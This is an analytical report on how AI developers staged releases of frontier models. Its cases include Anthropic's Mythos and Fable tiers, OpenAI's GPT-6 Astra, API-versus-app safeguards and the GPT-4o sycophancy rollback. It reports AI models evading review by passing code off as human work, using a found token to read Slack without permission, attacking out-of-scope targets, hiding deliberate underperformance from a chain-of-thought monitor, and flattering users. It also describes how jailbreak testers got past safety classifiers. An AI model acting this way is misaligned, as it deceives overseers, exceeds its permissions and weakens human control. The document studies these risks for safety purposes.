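Anthropic called the final version of Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Staff trusted Mythos Preview more than earlier models, so they often gave it wider permissions and checked on it less.

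On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos Preview to a small number of outside organisations and not to the public. It gave the risk of misuse as its main reason. The model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without help. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing and wanted the model's abilities used for defence first. The partners maintain important software and could use the model only for cybersecurity.

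Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision to limit access did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, it had judged catastrophic risks to be low, and it thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. The policy covers catastrophes, and a wave of ordinary break-ins could do enormous damage without counting as one. An outsider could not have predicted from the policy alone that the public would have to wait for the model.

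The narrow audience also changed the safeguards. Anthropic sorted risky cyber requests into three groups: those with almost no innocent use, such as writing a computer worm; those with some innocent uses but a high potential for harm, such as developing an attack on a known vulnerability; and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It monitored all three but blocked none, so that the partners could do their work. In a general release of a similar model, it planned to block the first group and most or many requests in the second. A company that repairs web browsers has little reason to ask about biological viruses, and Anthropic kept its blocking classifiers for biological and chemical weapons even for partners, with exemptions only for approved users.

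Anthropic put its tests of ordinary conversation, such as those for political bias and users' wellbeing, in an appendix. It considered them "less relevant" because so few people would use the model. A few security teams will seldom ask for medical or political advice, so they would rarely encounter flaws in it. Anthropic ran the tests anyway, to the standard it uses for a full public release, and planned to use what it learned from the model in later releases.

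Anthropic warned the partners about misaligned actions and urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that would be hard to reverse. It said that a Claude Code setting called auto mode, which can block risky commands, would reduce the danger but probably not remove it. This left the partners to limit the model's permissions themselves, which they could probably do better than the public could. But they also maintained software that many other people depend on.

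Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on Mythos Preview, examines six ways the model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It leaves out any others that depended on outside use, because the model was not generally available. It rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic could not rely on narrow permissions to rule out any of the six, because its staff used the model so widely that it had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved.

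### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

Two months later, Anthropic released the same weights at two access tiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards.

The main danger, cyberattacks, had grown since April. In Anthropic's test on an older Firefox engine without some of the browser's usual protections, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88% of 250 attempts, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview and 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best Anthropic model already available to the public. The danger in biology had grown too. In a test on protecting rice from an engineered disease, three teams of general biologists and AI specialists worked with Mythos 5, and two of them produced better plans than all three teams that included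 plant disease specialists. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping with new kinds of biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, separate systems that check for dangerous requests. For cyber requests they work in two steps. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to another language model. That model blocks the conversation or lets it continue, based partly on the probe's result. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the default is a refusal with a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model, and work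 on building frontier AI systems.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, so most people got nearly all the benefit of the stronger model. People with harmless questions in the restricted fields were worse off. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model sooner. This loss grows with the number of users, like the small loss per conversation in the break-even formula, but it is concentrated on biologists and security workers. Anthropic planned to offer some biomedical researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones.

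#### How hard the classifiers were to get past

The classifiers work well against people who make no effort to avoid them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into attacks, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind a conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. With this attacker, Fable 5 completed 5% of short, mostly simple cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

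Anthropic's launch announcement cited a bug bounty, which offered outsiders money for finding ways past the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. This is indirect evidence about Fable 5, because according to the system card, the roughly 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts were against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Those attempts produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Fable 5 itself was tested in a private contest, where none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

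By the rule of three, 2,000 failures only rule out a success rate above about 1 in 670, even if later attackers are no better than the contestants. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce about 150 successes. Real attackers would also have advantages over the contestants, who could not rewind a conversation after a block or, without API access, run highly automated attacks.

Specialists made more progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. Its testers extended the method to agents in about two more days. The agents sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row but could not reliably finish long tasks. The institute was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. Another outside team, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to attack a Firefox vulnerability despite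 safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The team had spent five days adapting a method that had worked on an earlier version.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. It also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests. With millions of users, someone will almost certainly find a bypass, so limiting how long it works may be more realistic than preventing it. But this plan would not work for downloadable weights, and it does little if the first successful attack causes most of the harm.

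#### Two more ways for the model to cause harm

General availability also led Anthropic to assess two risks from misaligned actions that it had left out for Mythos Preview. A misaligned model could undermine research at another large AI developer or distort decisions in a major government, for example by shaping the information that reaches officials. Anthropic had already considered both risks for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were also generally available.

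Neither risk depends much on the total number of users. Anthropic thought that most of the research risk would come from other frontier developers using the model, and only governments can bring about the other risk. General availability matters here because it can give access to a few organisations where a misaligned action would do unusual damage.

Anthropic rated monitoring as a weak protection against both risks, because it can see far less of what its model does at a customer than inside the company. It mostly expected customers to notice clumsy or inexplicable actions themselves. It rated other protections as moderate. Its tests suggested that the model was unlikely to attempt sabotage. Its terms forbid rivals to use Claude to build competing models, and the classifier for frontier AI work makes Fable 5 less useful to anyone who ignores them. It argued that governments adopt new technology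 cautiously and would give the model narrower permissions than Anthropic's own staff do.

Anthropic therefore kept its overall rating for alignment risk at "very low", though it still considered the risk higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Its main argument was that Mythos 5 was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, and was no better than earlier models at avoiding detection. Staff were already using Mythos Preview and the public was already using Opus 4.8, so Mythos 5 seemed to add little risk.

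This reasoning has two weaknesses. People may give a more capable model wider permissions, as in Anthropic's mountain guide comparison, so equally good behaviour does not guarantee equal risk. And Anthropic expects governments to be cautious partly because AI models do not yet have a reputation for being highly reliable. If the models improve, that caution will weaken.

Both tiers received a model known to take misaligned actions. During internal use, Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. In one case, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Fable 5's new classifiers detect dangerous subjects, so they would not flag a model doing this while it worked on an ordinary shopping website. Anthropic also found that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and addressed this largely through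 the model's instructions in the consumer app.

The export-control order of 12 June removed both versions, although one was public and the other was restricted to vetted partners. After restoring them, Anthropic used the same two tiers for its next models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes a single model released in two versions, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos available on application to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

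### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model with a "Critical" rating for cyber capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts asked the model to attack a widely used browser and supervised it only for safety. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

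OpenAI first tightened the rules for its own staff, with tests that could block internal use and an initial period of restricted access. It then released the model broadly but held back its strongest cyber functions. Ordinary users cannot get help with large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities or with combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. Qualified defenders can apply to Daybreak, a trusted-access programme that OpenAI planned to open in phases. OpenAI started with a limited set of organisations under the full public safeguards, and intended to permit more advanced work as it improved its safeguards and its checks on users.

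Daybreak Blue is a more permissive setting within the programme. In OpenAI's tests, it raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% under standard access to 92% on tasks that involved writing a small attack to prove that a vulnerability is real. For authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests from accounts that it considers high-risk, so the same weights respond differently depending on what OpenAI knows about the user.

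#### The flaws that OpenAI knew about

Astra also had a version of the password flaw. Before launch, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to grade the model's behaviour. In 34 tasks, about one in 1,600, the monitor flagged something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. The model found the service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. OpenAI found that Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had about half as many serious flags overall.

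If the hypothetical company's engineers gave Astra 20,000 tasks a day, this rate would produce about 13 serious flags a day. A coding service with a million tasks a day would have more than 600. OpenAI warns that the replay is a better guide to internal use than to outside use, because customers' tasks differ from those of its staff. The second figure could therefore be much too high or much too low.

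The UK AI Security Institute found more serious behaviour in simulations. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by slipping malicious code into open-source software or inventing false identities to deceive the software's developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. The institute could not tell whether Astra attacked only because it suspected that the targets were not real.

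OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because it behaved better than the one people were already using. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to outside users, which takes significant computing power. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text it writes to reason before answering, and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs at the same time as the model, so, like the internal monitor, it may act too late to prevent harm.

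How well this works depends on how customers connect to the model. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot link the requests or stop the agent automatically. OpenAI does not use the monitor at all on Chat Completions, an older interface, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Two API customers with the same number of users may therefore have quite different protection.

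This kind of monitoring was also less reliable with Astra, which OpenAI's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) lists among the most important facts about the model. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI replied that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that without such instructions Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions.

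That reply depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. In the replay of staff tasks, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the cases where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is fairly good evidence that the improvement is real. But Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had only three days for its tests and found high rates of suspicion. It did not regard the low rates of bad behaviour in those tests as substantial evidence either way.

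On 29 September, OpenAI widened Astra's permissions by launching dots, agents based on Astra that run continuously, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and can follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI treated this as a new source of risk and ran more tests. In one test, the agents received 16,600 emails containing hidden attacks, and none succeeded. If each email were an independent trial, the true success rate would probably be below 1 in 5,500. But the emails came in 100 batches, and if success depends mostly on how an agent behaves throughout a batch, the test only shows that fewer than about 3% of batches would include a successful attack.

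### Misuse and misaligned actions compared

The companies varied the safeguards against misuse much more than those against misaligned actions:

| Release | Users | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing partners | Monitored, not blocked | Warning to partners |
| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards lifted | Disclosed in the system card |
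| Fable 5, June | Anyone | Blocked, or passed to a weaker model | Disclosed in the system card |
| Astra, September | Public and API customers | Blocked above a certain level of risk | Disclosed, with monitoring where the interface allows |
| Astra with Daybreak Blue, September | Vetted defenders | Many more permitted | Disclosed, with monitoring where the interface allows |

Mythos 5, released to partners, and Fable 5, released to the public, are the best evidence of how breadth of access affects safeguards, because Anthropic released them on the same day with the same weights. Only Fable 5 had cyber classifiers, so its wider audience must be the reason for them. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are harder to compare because Anthropic built both a new model and better safeguards in the two months between them. The wider release in June therefore does not show that the company had become more willing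 to accept the same risk.

For misuse, the companies cared mainly about who the users were. Neither system card sets a limit on the number of users or gives a rate of successful jailbreaks that would stop a public launch. Omitting these figures is sensible if one success is enough to cause most of the harm, but less sensible for attacks that each do limited damage, such as emptying one person's bank account, because the total harm then depends heavily on the number of users.

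For misaligned actions, both companies relied heavily on comparisons with earlier models. A good argument for this is that if OpenAI had held Astra back, its customers would have kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved about twice as often in the replay. But total harm could still rise. If customers give Astra more than about twice as many tasks as they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of serious cases goes up, and a model that can break into a browser may do more damage in each case.

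Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview also shows that misaligned actions can be corrected. Between February and April, staff found severe problems, and changes in training removed or greatly reduced them before most partners received the model. But neither company stated in advance how rare such actions had to be before the model moved to the next tier.

### Money and computing capacity

Sceptics can explain part of this pattern without mentioning safety. The most advanced models take a lot of computing power to run, so a company that can't serve everyone has a reason to start with a few large customers, and it gets better publicity by calling this caution than by admitting a shortage. A company with enough capacity has a commercial reason to launch before its rivals. In either case, the company could sincerely believe its safety argument and still choose the release date for other reasons.

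The companies' own documents contain some evidence for this. Anthropic said that it had held back Mythos Preview "largely" because of its cyber skills, so it may have had other reasons too. In June it announced Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, as one would expect if the new model was cheaper to run. It openly based part of the launch on capacity. Customers who paid by use, including everyone on the API, had full access from the first day. Subscribers had it at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again.

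This order makes little sense as a safety measure. An attacker can automate thousands of attempts much more easily through an API than through a chat window, so a company that staged access by risk would probably have started with the subscribers. Anthropic didn't describe the order as a safety measure. It said it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, and wanted to give subscribers access sooner rather than later.

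The companies also seem to have been in a hurry. The UK institute was still making progress against Fable 5's safeguards on launch day. It also had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors can follow the model when it acts as an agent.

Anthropic says that launching early made its model somewhat less useful but not less safe, because it used classifiers that were too strict instead of waiting for more precise ones. OpenAI points out that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards before its leaders approved the launch, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. Anthropic also accepted annoying paying customers with false alarms, and OpenAI used computing power for monitoring instead of selling it.

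A shortage of computing power can explain why a company limits the number of users, but not why it chooses organisations that defend important software, forbids them to use the model for anything else, or blocks cyber requests from all other users. The shortage better explains the timing of the public release. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. It set no numerical threshold for those safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public got access in June because the safeguards were ready or because Anthropic had enough computing power.

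## Developer API and consumer app

OpenAI has at least twice released a model in ChatGPT while keeping it out of the API. Anthropic gave API customers longer-lasting access to Fable 5 than it gave its app subscribers. Neither approach is obviously wrong, because the API and the app expose different people to a flaw in different ways.

### Who uses each tier, and how much

In an app, users read the model's answers themselves. Some users are in crisis, and some are children, even where the rules exclude children. Anthropic restricts claude.ai, its consumer app, to adults, but a fourteen-year-old can lie about their age.

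An API customer's software might sort invoices with nobody reading the results, or it might help eight-year-olds with homework. Anthropic allows businesses to serve minors if they add further safeguards, so one API customer could bring more children to the model than the app does. Anthropic would know who the customer was, but probably not the children's ages.

Apps usually limit how much each person can use a model. When OpenAI extended deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to its $20-a-month Plus plan in February 2025, Plus subscribers got 10 queries a month and those on the $200 Pro plan got 120 (Willison, 2025). Getting 10,000 reports a month would have required 84 Pro accounts, at a cost of $16,800 a month. With an API, one customer can script all those requests from a single account, within its budget and rate limit. A monthly limit helps against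 propaganda or fraud, which need volume, but does little to protect a parent who gets the wrong dose in answer to a first question.

The tiers can also differ in how much data the developer keeps for investigating flaws. Businesses that handle confidential data often want the developer to keep as little of it as possible, which makes flaws harder to investigate. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Mythos-class models removes this difference because it also applies when customers use the models through another company's service. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

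Companies that build on an API add their own instructions, tools and screens, so the same model can behave differently in each product. API access can also be more restricted than access through a consumer app. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, that only approved security defenders can use through the API.

### What Anthropic fixed with a system prompt

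A system prompt is text that whoever runs a product gives the model before every conversation, usually without the user seeing it. Changing the prompt changes how the model behaves in that product without changing the model's weights. Anthropic writes the system prompt for claude.ai. API customers write their own or leave it blank, so they don't automatically get anything Anthropic adds to the claude.ai prompt.

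The National Eating Disorders Association in the US has closed its helpline, so Anthropic uses the claude.ai system prompt to direct people to another organisation's line. Anthropic warns that the model may still give the old number through the API.

The system card for Fable 5 describes more serious problems of the same kind. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the underlying model was more likely than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, to suggest substitute behaviours for self-harm. Clinicians dispute the use of these substitutes, which have not been shown to reduce the urge. The model also more often gave people a diagnosis, such as depression, that they had not mentioned. Both models sometimes agreed, at about the same rate, that self-harm was an effective way to cope or that avoiding professional help was reasonable.

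On child safety, the model refused clearly harmful requests but could give too much detail in response to ambiguous ones. When a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, it recognised that someone could misuse the answer and added caveats, but still gave specific examples of what groomers say. In a few cases, the summary of its reasoning contained sensitive material that the final answer left out.

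Anthropic changed the claude.ai prompt before launch and tested the model with and without it. Policy experts wrote a character, a goal and a set of tactics for each conversation, and a Claude model played the user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table gives the share that passed, with Anthropic's margins of error in percentage points:

| Subject and model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
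|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 | 58% ± 14 | 96% ± 6 |
| Suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 | 61% ± 10 | 85% ± 7 |
| Suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 4.6 | 74% ± 9 | 82% ± 8 |
| Child safety, Fable 5 | 88% ± 5 | 96% ± 3 |
| Child safety, Opus 4.8 | 89% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 |
| Child safety, Sonnet 4.6 | 92% ± 3 | 85% ± 4 |

On self-harm, Fable 5 had the lowest score of the three without the prompt and the highest with it. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of the ranking, but Fable 5's rise from 58% to 96% is too large to fall within them. A company choosing a model for a companionship app could easily pick the wrong one if it looked only at the claude.ai column. Fable 5's new classifiers seem to have made little difference here, since Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested without them, scored 54%.

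Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with the prompt than without it, and the difference was as large as the two margins of error combined. This may be chance, but it is a reason to test each model with the exact prompt it will run with, instead of assuming that good instructions help every model.

The testers designed the conversations to be difficult, so these scores do not measure failure rates in ordinary use. Suppose a companionship app built on the API had 10,000 conversations as hard as those in the self-harm test. At the rates in the table, Fable 5 would handle about 4,200 of them badly with no system prompt and about 400 with the claude.ai system prompt.

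The problem barely showed in tests of single messages. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to potentially risky messages about suicide or self-harm 99.34% of the time without the prompt and 99.95% with it. The flaw therefore matters most for API customers whose users have long conversations with the model, and hardly at all for a company that sends it one invoice at a time.

#### Whether a prompt counts as a fix

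Changing a prompt is much faster than retraining a model, and the company can reverse the change within minutes if it goes wrong. It also limits the side effects to one product. Fable 5 refused 0.49% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects with the claude.ai prompt and 0.01% without it. A business that trains crisis counsellors might reasonably prefer the model without those extra refusals, because its staff need to practise difficult conversations.

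Even in the app, the new prompt did not fully fix the model's behavior. It made the substitute suggestions and the diagnoses less common, but only partly reduced the model's tendency to support people who avoided professional help. It had less effect on the model's tendency to agree that self-harm works as a way to cope. Anthropic said it was considering training future models to correct this.

For the API, Anthropic encouraged developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users might be in distress, and to limit access to the reasoning summaries where children or malicious users might be present. Developers can copy much of the safeguard text from the public claude.ai prompt, but they would have to test it again alongside their own instructions. A shoe shop that adds a chatbot to its website also has little reason to read the self-harm section of a 300-page document, even though a customer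 may confide in the chatbot.

Anthropic treated misuse differently by running Fable 5's classifiers for cyberattacks and biology on API traffic too, so developers get them automatically. It could do something similar for self-harm by including a short safety prompt in the API by default and letting developers remove it. Some would find this annoying, but the shoe shop would be protected even if it didn't know about the flaw.

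The card's summary describes the flaw as "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt". This is accurate for people who use claude.ai, but a product built on the API still had the flaw on launch day unless its developer had fixed it.

### Answers about voting

Anthropic found a similar difference in a small review of election requests. Someone asked the model to write messages to voters that would appear to come from local residents. The model's reasoning included a note that this could be deceptive, but it still wrote the messages. The system prompt on claude.ai reduced the problem in that app.

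Wrong information about how to vote is a reliability flaw, and a test for it may cover only the API or only the consumer app. Suppose researchers send voting questions to a model through its API and find that one in five answers is wrong or out of date. The developer replies that its app has safeguards not active in the test.

If the app is more accurate, its users get fewer wrong answers than the test suggests, but that does not protect anyone who gets voting information from a product built on the API. A local newspaper that uses the model to answer readers' questions might give wrong answers at the rate the researchers found.

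If the app makes as many mistakes as the API, it has the flaw too, and its extra safeguards do little to prevent them. The developer could settle this by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and publishing the error rates.

Access to web search is a plausible reason for the app and the API to differ. Voting procedures vary between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. A model that relies on its training will give some outdated answers, so it needs to look up the current rules. An app's operator can switch on web search for everyone, but API customers may have to switch it on themselves and pay for it. When OpenAI extended web search to more of its API models in 2025, prices started at $10 per 1,000 calls, according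 to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*, so a developer with a tight budget might leave it out.

Researchers have known for years that a model can answer differently through its developer interface (API) than in its consumer app. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through their APIs and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that APIs do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Automated testing is easier through an API, so outside tests of "a chatbot" may often measure behaviour that app users never see. A company that tests its app and then sells the model to developers can just as easily make the opposite mistake.

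A model that does well on one election test may still do poorly on another. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with 300 harmful requests about elections. The model handled 298 of them safely through the API and all 300 in claude.ai, and it refused none of 300 harmless requests on either. This test measured whether the model would help people break Anthropic's rules, so a model could do well on it without knowing the deadline for registering to vote in a particular county.

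### When the app came before the API

OpenAI launched deep research for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company then did more human and automated testing of certain risks before offering it more widely, and Plus subscribers got it on 25 February. API customers got it on 26 June, almost five months after the launch.

OpenAI's delay in releasing deep research through its API is weak evidence that it considered persuasion a flaw it had to fix before releasing the model there, although people often give the risk of mass persuasion as the reason. OpenAI originally wrote that it would offer the model only in ChatGPT while it rethought how to assess persuasion, according to All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*. The company withdrew that explanation almost immediately. An update to TechCrunch's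 *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet* reports that OpenAI called the wording incorrect and said its persuasion research was separate from its decision about the API.

One argument in the corrected card still depends on the access tier. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as medium and considered the model poorly suited to mass campaigns because it was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had low rate limits. The model would still be slow and need as much computing power in an API, but its rate limits depended on how OpenAI sold it. The company would therefore have needed either to keep the API's limits low or to show that the other two reasons were enough.

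The second case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released to paying ChatGPT users on 5 February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) described it as the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. OpenAI said it was "working to safely enable API access soon", but did not specify which safeguard the API still lacked. According to Goldman's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026), the concern was that full API access would let people automate the model at scale.

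The API opened in late February, about three weeks after the app. During those weeks, OpenAI could watch how people used the model in its own products, where it sent some risky requests to the older GPT-5.2. Security researchers could apply for fuller access through a vetting programme.

OpenAI held back the API, but the model still reached other companies' products. On 9 February, GitHub (2026) announced that it was gradually adding GPT-5.3-Codex to Copilot, its coding assistant. Administrators at business customers had to switch the model on before their staff could use it. This exception is consistent with OpenAI's caution about the API, because OpenAI could deal with one large partner more easily than with thousands of unknown developers.

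Delaying the API did not rule out automation, because ChatGPT subscribers could use the model through a command-line tool, which a programmer can run repeatedly from a script. The limits on each subscription would have made large-scale misuse slower and more expensive. But a single skilled attacker might not need much volume, so delaying an API protects less against a break-in than against mass email fraud.

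### Recording where each fix works

A flaw is fixed for an access tier only if the fix operates in that tier. A company can track this by recording where it fixed each known flaw and which products the fix reaches. Retraining changes the model's weights, so it reaches both the app and the API, though the company should still test the fix in both. A system prompt affects only the products that use it, and a monthly limit in the app doesn't restrict an API customer's script.

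A safeguard may cover only part of an API. OpenAI's monitor for Astra, for example, does not cover the older Chat Completions interface. Editing a system prompt could also bring back an old flaw without any change to the model. Anthropic notes that it updates system prompts on a different schedule from its models, and that its Fable 5 results describe only early June 2026, so it should repeat the relevant tests after each prompt edit.

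Developers who build on an API often know their users better than the model's maker does, so it is reasonable to give them some of the responsibility. But asking them to add a safeguard doesn't ensure that they will. The company with the children's medicine flaw can launch its phone app if it instructs the model, in the app's system prompt, to look up every dose and tests show that this works. The flaw should still block the API for any customer that might give medical advice, such as a pharmacy chain, until the customer's own chatbot passes the same tests.

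## What small rollouts detect and miss

A chatbot can pass every test its developer sets and still behave badly with the public, so companies often try a new version on a small share of users first. The usual method is an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares how the two groups respond. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in the test liked the update, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Within days the company withdrew it because the model was flattering people and encouraging bad ideas.

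### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the four kinds of checks the company ran before the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) adds details from interviews with current and former employees.

| Check | How it works | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
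| Offline tests | The model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and OpenAI scores the answers | Generally good |
| Expert checks | Experienced staff talk to the model at length to see how it behaves | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety tests | OpenAI checks mainly whether malicious users can get harmful help, and how the model answers questions about suicide and health | Among the best of the many candidate versions |
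| Small A/B test | OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them rather than be honest. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its release process.

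Accounts of the expert checks differ. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said the new version had felt off. If the employees are right, the company overruled a specific warning about the flaw that later forced it to withdraw the update.

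OpenAI released the update because the signals from users were positive, even though a few testers disliked how the model talked, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since a company that let staff block a launch whenever something felt off would delay many harmless updates. But OpenAI could have measured the problem that made testers uneasy by writing a few hundred messages describing foolish or dangerous plans, sending them to the old and new versions, and counting how often each version approved.

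The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

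Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. An A/B test can miss a gradual increase in flattery because it compares each new version only with the current one, and each difference may be too small to cause alarm.

### Why a bigger test would not have helped

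The A/B test measured user approval, which sycophancy raised. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training the update, and this added reward weakened the main one that had kept sycophancy in check. Because training had pushed the model towards answers that people would rate highly, a good score on the same kind of ratings in the A/B test was weak evidence that its answers were good.

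Suppose users prefer the new version in 55% of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about a third of a point. The larger test would make the company more certain that users prefer the update, but it would not show whether the update gives them worse advice.

Testing with more users helps the company find a rare flaw that it can recognise, because a larger test is more likely to include an example. The company still has to check for dangerous answers itself, because a parent who is told the wrong dose for their child may give the answer a thumbs-up.

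The full release revealed the flattery because people could post their conversations and compare them. Someone in a small A/B test who gets a strange answer has no way of knowing that thousands of others are getting similar ones, and a thumbs-down doesn't explain what was wrong. The complaints and the A/B results could both be accurate, because a new version wins the comparison if ninety people in a hundred slightly prefer it and the other ten find it unbearable.

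Experiments have since shown that users' approval can be badly misleading. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who used the critical one. They also rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

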